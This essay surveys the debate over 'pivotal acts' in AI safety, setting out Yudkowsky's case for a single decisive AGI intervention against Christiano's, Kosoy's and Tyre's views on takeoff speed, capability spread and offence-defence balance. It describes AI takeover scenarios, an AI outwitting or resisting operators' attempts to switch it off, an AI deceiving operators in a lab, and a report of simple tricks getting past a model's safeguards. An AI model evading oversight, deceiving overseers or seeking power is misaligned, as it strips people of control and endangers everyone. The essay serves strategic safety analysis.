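# Pivotal acts in AI safety strategy: necessary interventions and high-variance gambles

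## What a pivotal act is and what the debate is about

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that secures a good long-run outcome for humanity or makes one much more likely. Most people who use the term picture a single actor, such as a company or a government, using an advanced AI system to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term. MIRI is a research nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

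The AI in question is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ in detail. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for instance, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A superintelligence would be much smarter than people at every cognitive task. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) points out that the leading AI companies openly aim to build systems that can do anything a human can do. MIRI's researchers expect a catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

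Their worry is about alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its developers or users intend. A modern AI's goals come from an automated training process that sets billions of numbers inside the system, not from code that someone writes. No one can adjust those numbers by hand to give the AI a chosen goal, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. People disagree widely about how likely this is to end in disaster. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

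The acute risk period is the time when someone could build an AI that destroys or disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents them from doing so. In a strategy update, MIRI (2017) argued that ending this period has to come before almost everything else. People who make irreversible decisions about the far future under time pressure will probably make terrible ones, so humanity first needs a stable period in which to think. MIRI judged that the most likely way to get there was a "minimal aligned AGI", a system just capable enough to carry out the few science and engineering tasks that would end the danger. Carrying out those tasks would be a pivotal act.

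### The definition and why Yudkowsky guards it

Yudkowsky set out the term on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. Its *Pivotal act* page defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and also as good events that upset the gameboard, either settling a win or drastically raising the chance of one. Neither definition requires force, a lone actor or even AI. One example is enhancing human intelligence so much that the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. Other examples involve a limited AGI, which might prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising (perhaps only for a time, and with acceptable collateral damage), or might copy human minds into computers and run them at high speed.

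The example of copied minds best illustrates what Yudkowsky means by a pivotal act. Suppose an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as simulations 10,000 times faster than normal. Each day outside would give them about 27 years of working time. They could spend decades or centuries on alignment, checking everything, instead of racing the rest of the world at equal speed. They might still fail, but the act would count as pivotal anyway because it drastically changes the best strategy.

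Curing cancer is not a pivotal act, because it leaves the alignment problem unchanged. Neither is making a billion dollars on the stock market or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

Yudkowsky also declared the term "guarded", meaning that writers should take special care not to stretch it, because he worries about a particular kind of argument. Suppose a funder who is worried about extinction offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant would rather write about driverless trucks and unemployment because they know how to finish that paper. The applicant argues that unemployment could slow economic growth, that slow growth could make countries more hostile, and that hostile countries will find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but truckers' jobs are one of a great many small influences on world growth, and almost anything has some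 effect on the far future. Yudkowsky calls this a bait-and-switch because the applicant wins attention by pointing to extinction and then works on something else.

More exotic projects can fail for the same reason. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI sealed so tightly that it can only confirm that theorems chosen in advance have proofs. It would help mathematics, which helps alignment research, but nobody has named a theorem whose provability would save the world. Yudkowsky writes that MIRI would make the device a high priority if somebody found a world-saving use for it.

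Yudkowsky uses a deck of cards to illustrate what counts as pivotal. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous, and the many other cards are lesser systems such as chess programs and voice assistants. The dealing continues until an ace appears or some card stops the game. Consumer demand for voice assistants instead of general AI is therefore no comfort, because dealing an ordinary card leaves all the aces in the deck. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game would continue. A card that only slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal. Neither would one that only raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though Yudkowsky would be very glad of it.

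The 51% card is not pivotal, although cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Yudkowsky does not deny that value, but he reserves "pivotal" for changes to the game so large that people should now play it differently. After a one-point gain, they should mostly carry on as before. The definition sets no threshold between a gain of one point and a gain of eighty, and Yudkowsky concedes some borderline cases, such as a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies. More awkwardly, forty cards worth one point each would raise the odds of survival from 50% to 90%, yet none of them would count as pivotal.

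### How people came to use the term differently

Yudkowsky wrote the Arbital page in 2015, and for six years the word "pivotal" covered disasters as well as rescues. An AI that seized the universe for its own ends was also a "pivotal event". This caused confusion because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, so the difficulty of a pivotal event depended heavily on which kind was meant. On 16 November 2021, an editor rewrote the page with Yudkowsky's agreement, restricting "pivotal act" to the good events and using "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones.

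The change came just as the term was spreading. The *Pivotal Acts* index on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, dates a long exchange between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo to the day before the change. The exchange was one of a series of conversations that MIRI published that year. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon (2022) recalls that the term took off with those conversations, and suspects that most people picked up its meaning from context and never read the definition.

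Raemon complained that people had begun to call anything a pivotal act if it delayed AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with some way of turning the extra years into a lasting good outcome. This seems like the right test, and it can be applied to current proposals. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. By the commenter's test, that delay would be pivotal only if people used the time to learn how to build superintelligence safely.

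Usage has also drifted towards force. The explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?* gives the typical meaning as a unilateral action with powerful AI, usually one that holds back AI progress or limits other actors, for example by destroying computing hardware. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, was frustrated that people take the phrase to mean "deploy AGI to take over the world" and then object to letting a powerful AI loose, as if that were the defining feature. Others were unsure what the term covered. The *Pivotal act* entry on Issa Rice's wiki lists, as one of the things to clarify, whether destroying the world counts.

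Mayer is right about the definition, but people who associate the term with a takeover have reason to. Several of Yudkowsky's examples need an AGI, MIRI's 2017 strategy centered on a single project with a technological lead, and an actor that prevents every hostile superintelligence must somehow stop other people from building them. The reasonable course is to keep the Arbital meaning and treat a lone actor using AI as the usual case.

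Some would prefer to drop the term "pivotal act". One commenter on Raemon's post argued that it draws an artificial line between possible actions and tempts people to look for heroic ones. A heroic team of firefighters might save a nuclear power plant on a bad day, the commenter argued, but most of the plant's safety comes from layered defences that keep one failure from causing the next. A defender of the term replied that AGI is a new kind of event with its own dynamics, so general lessons about complex systems have little bearing on it. The defender also argued that no smooth process leads to a good future without major deliberate actions.

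### Two questions that people run together

These two commenters disagreed about whether a good outcome depends on one or a few specific interventions or could come from many small contributions. An intervention is necessary if a good outcome is very unlikely without it, and sufficient if it makes a good outcome very likely whatever else happens.

A pivotal act need not be necessary or sufficient. The fast-running researchers might never solve alignment, so creating them is not sufficient. If enhancing human intelligence would serve just as well, creating them is not necessary either. It may still be necessary for somebody to carry out at least one pivotal act. That is a much weaker claim than that one particular act is indispensable, and people who say that humanity "needs a pivotal act" do not always make clear which they mean.

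The other question is whether people who expect a bad outcome should take large gambles. A high-variance strategy makes both very good and very bad results more likely. For example, a football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for a corner, even though it may well concede another goal, because it is already losing. Some people who expect AI to go badly for humanity reason in the same way.

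An answer to one of the two questions does not settle the other, and there are real proposals for all four combinations of answers. People conflated the two because MIRI's researchers, who wrote about decisive acts, are also among the most pessimistic people in the field. Believing in decisive acts therefore came to look like favoring desperate measures.

Scher and colleagues propose a single international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence. They say the "only acceptable solution" is to prevent its creation until the risks are under control. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Existing AI would stay in use. The plan is the opposite of a gamble because it gives up the benefits of more capable systems to prevent the worst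 result, although Scher and colleagues admit that it creates some openings for authoritarian abuse. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but a good outcome would still require somebody to solve alignment during the halt.

A plan can be just as specific and still be a gamble. In one plan, a single national project races through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly build much more capable successors. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also by MIRI researchers, rejects this path as extremely dangerous and infeasible to carry out safely. The winner might be able to end the acute risk period if the plan worked, but if alignment failed, the project would itself cause the catastrophe. A pivotal act in the usual sense carries the same danger, because an AI strong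 enough to stop every rival is strong enough to do enormous harm if its developers have misjudged it. MIRI already recognized this danger in 2017. It wanted a pivotal act to be attempted only by a project with a large lead, trustworthy command and a deep understanding of its own system, and it believed that no existing project met all its conditions.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch suggests that many people and institutions each contribute to a change as large as a pivotal act would bring about. He accepts that this takes more coordination than a single act, but expects it to be more feasible and to involve less extreme risk-taking.

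Yet spreading the work over many contributions does not make a plan safe. A 2025 post on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an approach called "Bumpers". Developers surround an early AGI with many layers of checks, none of them decisive, in the hope that one layer will catch what another misses. The post argues that existing techniques can probably align early AGI systems, at least under ideal conditions, but it concedes that researchers are unlikely to understand the risk well enough in the short term to predict reliably whether a given attempt will succeed. Developers who follow this approach therefore largely give up on confident, principled arguments for safety and make a bet instead. It may be a good bet, but other people would share the losses if it failed.

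## The argument that a single decisive act is necessary

Yudkowsky has made the best-known case that humanity needs a decisive act. He made it in his 2021 conversations with Ngo and again in 2022, in a long list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone. In both places he was answering other people's doubts, so the steps lie scattered. In order, they are:

1. A misaligned AGI could kill everyone.
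2. Soon after one project can build such an AGI, several others will be able to.
3. At least one of them will not refrain.
4. An AI weak enough to be safe cannot stop them.
5. People cannot stop them without AGI.
6. So the first project must align an AGI powerful enough to be dangerous, and use it for one very large act that stops everyone else.

### Why there is a deadline

Yudkowsky sees no reason for AI to stop improving at the human level. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, overtook all human knowledge of the game in about a day. In Yudkowsky's usual scenario, a much smarter AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the results. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that kill everyone at once. Nobody would survive to learn from the mistake, so people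 have to get alignment right on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try".

His standard for getting it right is low. He would accept an AGI that did the decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he writes, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he claims they will run out of time before they learn what that textbook would contain.

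The leading project would have limited time to act because other developers would catch up. The chips that AI runs on, graphics processing units (GPUs), are already everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky supposed that five other actors would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading project could. He told Ngo that for between three months and two years, few enough actors would have AGI that they could all choose not to push it to a lethal level. After that, safety would depend on everyone who had caught up.

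Simple arithmetic shows why he finds this hopeless. Suppose that six actors can build the system and that each independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all six hold back is 0.9^6, or about 53%. With twenty actors it is about 12%. But the actors' decisions would no longer be independent if a law or treaty bound many of them at once. The claim that someone will build the system therefore depends on the claim that people cannot stop one another without AGI.

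Yudkowsky writes that if powerful actors all refrain from building AGI, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software comes to a severe halt across the whole Earth. He therefore allowed that the danger could in principle be ended without an AGI, but he held that no government would do what such a halt requires. His colleagues at MIRI have since made a global halt their main proposal.

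Even if something must stop the other developers, it does not follow that a single act must do it. That conclusion also requires the premise, which Yudkowsky defends elsewhere, that smaller measures will not add up to enough. The argument also assumes that the world must prevent dangerous AIs from being built and could not defend itself against them, which is true only if attack is much easier than defence.

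### The claim that no weak pivotal act exists

People often try to avoid the argument by proposing to use AI only for some harmless task. Yudkowsky answers that a harmless AI is easy to make but useless. A sponge is safe, he says, but building one does not stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later. A weak pivotal act would require an AI that is too weak to be dangerous but can still prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky says nobody has found such an act because none exists.

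He supports this by arguing that if people could carry out the act by themselves, they should already be doing it rather than waiting for AI. If they could not, the reason is that they are up against other capable people who do not want to be stopped. They would then need an AI that can find plans they could never have found, and such an AI is dangerous.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to build an AI with only the useful half of that ability, and that the knowledge will probably come too late, though he does not call it impossible. He compares the problem to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Almost any method of driving a red car also works on a blue car, and an automated training process will find the general method first. In the same way, he expects that an AI able to design molecular machines would, by default, also be able to outwit its operators. Developers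 also cannot use trial and error to train an AI for a decisive task such as disabling the world's computers, because somebody would notice the attempts before it had failed a thousand times.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". As he described it to Ngo, self-replicating machines spread through the open air and melt every GPU in the world, and nothing else. People have often mistaken this for his plan, but he says it is not. He uses it as a stand-in because he believes that any act large enough to work is one that politicians, and possibly his own circle, would not discuss. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed. The task is also harder to align than it needs to be, because the machines would have to work in a complicated environment full of things they must not harm. He had another act in mind that he considered easier, but he did not name it.

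Yudkowsky uses the example to test alignment proposals. When someone offers a method for making AI safe, he asks whether it would work on a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He finds that many clever proposals fail immediately, either because the system they describe could not do anything so large or because the method could not control a system that could. The test is useful if he is right about how powerful an AI the world needs. But he has not disclosed the act he actually has in mind, so nobody else can check whether it requires as much power as he says.

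Ngo suggested several less drastic options. One was to monitor every AGI project so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing a secret race. Yudkowsky replied that countries would never accept monitoring that tight, and that any monitoring they did accept would fail once the know-how spread. He added that the plan needed little help from AI, so people could attempt it now, but he asked them not to because he thought it would backfire. Ngo also suggested producing arguments or demonstrations frightening enough to make world leaders restrict AI. Yudkowsky took this to mean superhuman manipulation, which he considers about the worst thing to try to align an AI to do.

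Ngo's main candidate was alignment research. He could imagine an AI that is better than people at science but has little drive to act in the world, perhaps because it was never trained to pursue anything for longer than a few days. Yudkowsky thought that having an AI solve alignment would be more dangerous than having it design molecular machines, because it would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He also denied that limiting an AI to writing plans for people to carry out would make it safe, because he thought the danger comes from how hard the plans are to find.

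Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversations, explained the point by analogy with a laser. A plan that reliably pushes history towards one narrow result has to correct for obstacles, as a laser aimed at a distant target would have to correct for fog and mirrors. People's attempts to switch the AI off or redirect it are also obstacles. Developers want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except these attempts, which Soares called a very unnatural thing to ask for. He suspected that the real disagreement was about whether the world needs such plans at all, or whether humanity could get by with much shallower systems.

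The dilemma behind this argument is weaker than it looks because it leaves out tasks that people know how to do but cannot do in sufficient quantity. A weak AI that worked as well as an ordinary engineer could be valuable if there were a million copies of it. Yudkowsky would reply that quantity is not the main difficulty. He told Ngo that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much easier than asking for a huge number of them, because the hard part is knowing how to make any. That is a good reply where people lack knowledge, as with molecular machines. It is less persuasive where they have the knowledge but lack labor, or where they lack political will that events might supply.

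### How quickly others catch up

There is now some evidence bearing on Yudkowsky's supposition of five actors in two years. Much of it concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Lags at release show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

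Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an estimate of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and reports an average of about four months on Epoch AI's general index. The choice of tests matters. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is a product of its era and that it is a mistake to measure old and new models on one fixed set.

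A case from 2026 shows how an ability can spread even when one developer restricts access to it. Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could construct sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Its caution delayed the spread of these abilities by five months, until the Chinese company Zhipu AI had a similarly capable model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

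But defenders used those months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. People already knew how to look for such flaws, and the AI let them do much more of it. Yudkowsky's dilemma leaves out this kind of useful, large-scale work, which falls far short of a pivotal act.

All of these lags are far shorter than two years, so the premise that abilities spread quickly has held up well for existing models. The lags are harder to apply to an AI that could destroy the world. They concern a single follower, whereas Yudkowsky spoke of five. They also start from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company decided never to release a dangerous system, these figures would not include it.

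Theft could cut the lag to almost nothing. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, discussed this risk in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He said that if a company produced very powerful AI and held off using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. So the leader's window for a careful decisive act is even less dependable than Yudkowsky's three months.

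The most important limitation is that the lead in ability a given lag represents depends on how fast models are improving. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every D months, and a follower is L months behind, the leader can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. Mozilla puts the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, so its figure of 4.4 months for the lag gives a ratio of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would give a ratio of 2^4.4, or about 21.

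The rapid spread of AI capabilities gives the first project a reason to act, but it also tends to take away the advantage the project would need. A leader whose AI is less than twice as capable as its rivals' is unlikely to be able to stop all of them by force. The conclusion that the first project both must and can act is therefore plausible only if AI improves so fast near the critical point that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming.

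### Christiano's alternative

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", Christiano accepts the premise that AGI could be lethal and has some sympathy for the claim that people will not stop one another. He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this could look like an abrupt coup. He also agrees that people may not reach a consensus about the danger until it is upon them, and that the world might then respond in a totally unproductive way. A policy of not building powerful AI, he agrees, would need a kind of cooperation between countries that has often failed when the stakes were clear.

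He nonetheless calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He writes that aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in several ways at once, and that no particular one has to be decisive.

Christiano expects AI to help with alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, by suggesting ideas, finding the problems with them and proposing repairs. By the time AI can double the speed of AI research, he argues, it should also be able to greatly speed up research on alignment. He thinks people could check the results, because in almost every field verifying a solution is much easier than coming up with one. Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify an AI's work on alignment.

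AI systems can also help demonstrate the danger convincingly. Yudkowsky's complaint about superhuman manipulation seems misplaced here. It applies to an AI that talks a president into a policy, but researchers can also persuade officials by showing them an AI that deceives its operators in a laboratory. Christiano's own remarks about unproductive responses give some reason to doubt that officials would then act sensibly.

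Finally, aligned AIs can use up what Christiano calls "free energy", meaning whatever an unaligned AI could exploit to grow explosively, such as poorly secured computers or profitable work that nobody has yet automated. If aligned AIs are already doing that work and guarding the computers, an unaligned newcomer has much less to exploit. It has to compete with systems about as capable as itself, and never gets the chance to outgrow everyone before they can react.

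This disagreement rests on different expectations about how AI will develop. In Yudkowsky's stories, a single system can build molecular machines while the rest of the world looks much as it does today. Christiano thinks this almost certainly won't happen. He argues that by the time any AI could overpower humanity that way, slightly weaker AIs will already have either killed people by more boring means or transformed research and development. He expects AI to improve itself as human researchers improve it, through a lot of ordinary research that gradually speeds up, with no threshold at which one project leaves all the others behind.

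Christiano also has a political objection. A company with enough power to restrict the world's computers could also impose a new world order, and states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Anyone who prefers this route to ordinary policy work has to be extremely confident that ordinary policy will fail. Christiano concedes that strict controls on AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives them a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival by any route.

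That comparison is awkward for Yudkowsky because he rules out a political solution as unlikely, yet he also thinks it unlikely that anyone will align an AGI in time to use it for a pivotal act. He therefore needs to show that the political solution is the less likely of the two. Pointing out that it has not happened yet is not enough, since a frightening incident could make political action possible within a month, even if it had been unthinkable for a decade.

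### Whether progress will be gradual

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, traced much of the dispute to the speed of takeoff, or how suddenly AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. If takeoff is fast enough, one actor creates a transformative AI while nobody else is close. Whatever that AI does will then determine the future, so it performs a pivotal act almost by definition. If takeoff is slow, many actors have similar systems throughout the transition, and nobody can perform a pivotal act.

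Kosoy finds a fairly fast takeoff plausible, and the reason is easiest to see in a model that Christiano himself has used. Let x be the capability of AI, and suppose that AI contributes to its own improvement so that dx/dt = kx². The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), a hyperbola that rises smoothly at first and then grows without limit as the date T approaches. Christiano has also suggested that a new technology starts out worse than the one it replaces and then overtakes it. The level of progress does not jump when this happens.

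Kosoy combines the two ideas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the capability of ordinary AI after t years is 20/(20 − t), so it starts at 1 and explodes in year 20. A new kind of AI, much better suited to improving itself, follows 2/(8 − t). It starts at only 0.25 and looks unimpressive for years. The curves cross after six years and eight months, when both reach 1.5. The highest available capability doesn't jump at that point, but it starts growing ten times as fast, and the explosion is 16 months away instead of more than 13 years. A project that had the new kind of AI to itself at that moment could pull far ahead of rivals that had seemed to be its equals.

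The model does not show that any such kind of AI exists. It shows that gradual progress so far, with short and fairly steady lags between present AI models, does not rule out a sudden change later. Kosoy believes that humans have several important abilities for which AI still lacks the right algorithms, and expects progress to come in spurts as researchers find those algorithms.

Kosoy also questions whether AI will speed up alignment research as much as Christiano hopes. Developers train an AI by scoring its work, and they may find it much easier to judge whether a new method makes AI more capable than whether it makes AI safe. In that case, automated research would help both capabilities and alignment research but widen the gap between them.

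Kosoy agrees with Yudkowsky on several of these points but dislikes the term "pivotal act" because it carries too many assumptions and draws people into unproductive political arguments. Kosoy prefers to speak of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI. On this view, the world still needs an aligned AI powerful enough to protect it, but the protection doesn't have to come as one event. A defense system could grow over years and could in principle belong to many parties.

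### Whether small contributions add up

The LessWrong commenter who argued that a nuclear power plant owes most of its safety to layered defences rather than heroes also complained that Yudkowsky and his allies keep treating matters of degree as binary. According to the commenter, they class an AI as either strong enough for a pivotal act or too weak for one, and tools for understanding AI as either working on strong systems or not, which leaves them no way to describe a partial success.

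The commenter also thought that as AI becomes more powerful, developers will want alignment for commercial reasons, because an AI that does what its users intend is a better product. Forces like this could lead to a safe outcome without any event that people would recognize as decisive at the time. The commenter did not claim that commercial incentives would be enough on their own.

Proponents of a decisive act replied that this sort of optimism persists because it is vague. Someone who proposes a particular act has to face its drawbacks and explain how it would end the danger, while someone who trusts in many small improvements never has to say which ones, or why they would be enough together. It is fair to ask for those details, and most accounts of gradual safety don't provide them. But this is an objection to how people argue, and it doesn't make a gradual path any less likely to exist.

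Yudkowsky gives a more substantial reply on his Arbital page. He observes that strained arguments for calling something pivotal often treat it as one input into a large pool with many others, as truckers' jobs are only one influence on world growth. The fast-running copies of researchers are different because there would be no similar researchers without the act, so their work could decide the outcome by itself.

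This is good advice for someone deciding what to work on, but it does not establish what the world needs. Contributions to a pool can be decisive together even if each is negligible, as with votes in an election. Christiano expects AI to increase the total supply of alignment research enormously, through many systems in many places. The result could be much like that of the copied researchers, except that no single project would have produced it in one step. The pool argument counts against his view only if the total stays too small, or if research on making AI more powerful grows just as fast and uses up the time gained.

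### What the disagreement comes down to

Christiano raises this objection even though he thinks the risk from AI is high. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening claim of his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and that people are as powerless to stop them as one person would be against the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

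His near-term estimates were also high. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that on the current path there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year. In 2022 he had already acknowledged that the world might go from large effects to unrecognizable change within months. Such a short schedule makes his own alternative harder to carry out, because alignment research, demonstrations and competition from aligned AIs all need time to build up, and they do so only if developers have AIs they can trust.

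Christiano and Yudkowsky both think AGI could kill everyone, and they differ little over whether dangerous abilities will spread or whether everyone will refrain from building dangerous AI. They disagree mainly about whether an AI weak enough to be safe can do enough to prevent catastrophe. Yudkowsky thinks an AI able to do the useful work will also be able to kill everyone, while Christiano expects a period in which AI is very useful and people can still control it. The argument's unstated premise that small measures do not add up depends on the same question, because small measures would need such a period to accumulate.

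The claim that people cannot stop AI development by themselves is a separate one that depends on politics and very little on the nature of intelligence. On this question, Christiano has moved from saying that policy has better odds than a pivotal act to asking for drastic restraint. He told Patel that the companies should halt their work on better algorithms until they can protect their systems and secrets from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying more bluntly, "I think they should stop that right now".

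If companies and governments can bring about such a halt, the claim that only an AGI can stop the race is false, and the argument for a decisive act by the first project fails. If they cannot, Christiano's remaining hope is that AIs will solve alignment during the intelligence explosion. He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Five years earlier, Yudkowsky had told Ngo that having AIs solve alignment was more dangerous than building the machines to melt every GPU.

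## Conditions under which defence would fail and prevention would be needed

Christiano hopes that aligned AIs will guard the world's computers and leave a new hostile AI nothing to exploit. Yudkowsky thinks no such defence would work, so someone has to stop anyone from ever switching a hostile AI on. They make opposite predictions about how a conflict between advanced AIs would go.

Eli Tyre's LessWrong post *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* identifies which features of an AGI conflict would make a preemptive act necessary. Tyre assumes the most capable AI is never far ahead of the next one, as in the slow takeoff Kosoy describes.

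### The three conditions

Tyre identifies the features that allow the microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's story to kill everyone at once.

One condition is that the hostile machines are offence-dominant, meaning that attacking with them is easier than defending against them. If it were just as easy to build machines that reliably destroyed the hostile ones, aligned AIs could build those, and nobody would need to strike first.

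The story also assumes that intelligence matters more than material resources. Tyre imagines two AIs that each command a fleet of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent AI would need to match the smarter one. In some contests it might need only a few, and humans and weaker AIs could then hold their own because they start out with far more resources. In other contests, no realistic number would be enough.

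Finally, someone who knew how to make the machines could do so for a few hundred dollars, and other people would have little chance of noticing in time.

Tyre combines these features into one condition. For any weapon w, let O(w) mean that it favors offence, I(w) that it favors the more intelligent side over the richer one, C(w) that it is cheap to develop and use, and Q(w) that someone could develop and use it quietly. Prevention is needed if

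there is a weapon w for which (O(w) or I(w)) and (C(w) or Q(w)).

An optimist about defence has to believe that every possible weapon either favours both the defender and the richer side or is both expensive and conspicuous, since a single exception is enough to make prevention necessary.

The term I(w) needs more care than Tyre gives it, because a contest that rewards intelligence helps whichever side is smarter, and that could be the defenders. It would help them if the leading AIs are aligned and the hostile one comes from a developer a few months behind. The attacker would benefit if the leading AI itself turns hostile or a hostile AI overtakes the rest. Offence dominance is worse in this respect because it lets even a weaker attacker win.

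Evidence on how much a small advantage helps is limited. In 2021, Andy Jones trained AI players of different sizes on the board game Hex and found that a player needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two games out of three. A simple model gives the same result. Each side draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power, and the side with the highest number wins. A side with r times its opponent's computing power therefore wins with probability r/(r + 1), which is about 91% when r is ten.

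If real conflict worked like Hex, a slight lead would not be decisive, and a large coalition of aligned AIs would usually beat one hostile AI. But even with a tenfold advantage, the coalition would lose about one time in eleven, which is far too often if losing means extinction. Hex also has fixed rules, whereas a superintelligence might win by finding moves that nobody knew were possible. And computing power is a material resource that increases intelligence, so the material resources and intelligence that Tyre compares are hard to separate for AI.

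### Nuclear weapons and restriction by cost

Nuclear weapons are strongly offence-dominant. A country can do little against a nuclear launch except threaten to retaliate. Yet more than eighty years after the first nuclear weapons were built, only about nine countries have them.

Tyre's explanation is that nuclear weapons are hard to make. They require scarce uranium and a long, complicated development process, which gives other countries time to notice the effort and obstruct it. In the formula, O(w) is true, but C(w) and Q(w) are both false, so the condition fails. Tyre thinks that if people could make a nuclear explosion from household materials, the world would have very little hope of controlling who had the weapons or preventing their use.

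Cost explains why few countries have nuclear weapons, but deterrence explains why those countries have not used them on one another. Deterrence works only if the victim of an attack can still destroy something the attacker values. This threat might not deter an AI, which could have copies of itself in many places and no attachment to any city or population. Some people reply that AIs of similar strength would prefer to bargain because they would be uncertain who would win. This is possible, but such uncertainty is a weaker protection than missile submarines that can retaliate after an attack.

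AI could also undermine nuclear deterrence. Tyre notes that machine learning might make it possible to locate the submarines that countries rely on for retaliation. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people access to destructive power. Of the two, wider access would create the greater need for prevention, because C(w) would then be true for weapons that only states can build today.

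Tyre doubts that governments could handle future weapons as they have handled nuclear ones. They would have to guess what the next generation of AIs might invent, ban it in advance, and hope that everything on the list turned out to be expensive. If humanity could do that, Tyre argues, it should simply ban AGI, since AGI would produce all the other technologies.

This is a good argument for aiming restrictions at AI development. Training a leading model takes large data centers full of specialized chips, so for now it resembles enriching uranium more than mixing household chemicals. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose depends on this, because its limits on computing power work only if inspectors can find the computers. Better algorithms would gradually weaken such a treaty by letting developers do the same work with less hardware.

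### The attacker picks the weak front

Tyre thinks the condition for prevention probably holds, mainly because of a selection effect. An attacker can choose any method of attack, so the defender has to be ready for all of them. If offence has the advantage on any front, the attacker will attack there. The defender's overall position is therefore as bad as its position on the worst front.

Suppose a defender has 100 fronts to protect and a 99% chance of holding each one. If the attacker tries them all and the results are independent, the chance that every front holds is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and a well-informed attacker wouldn't need to try them all.

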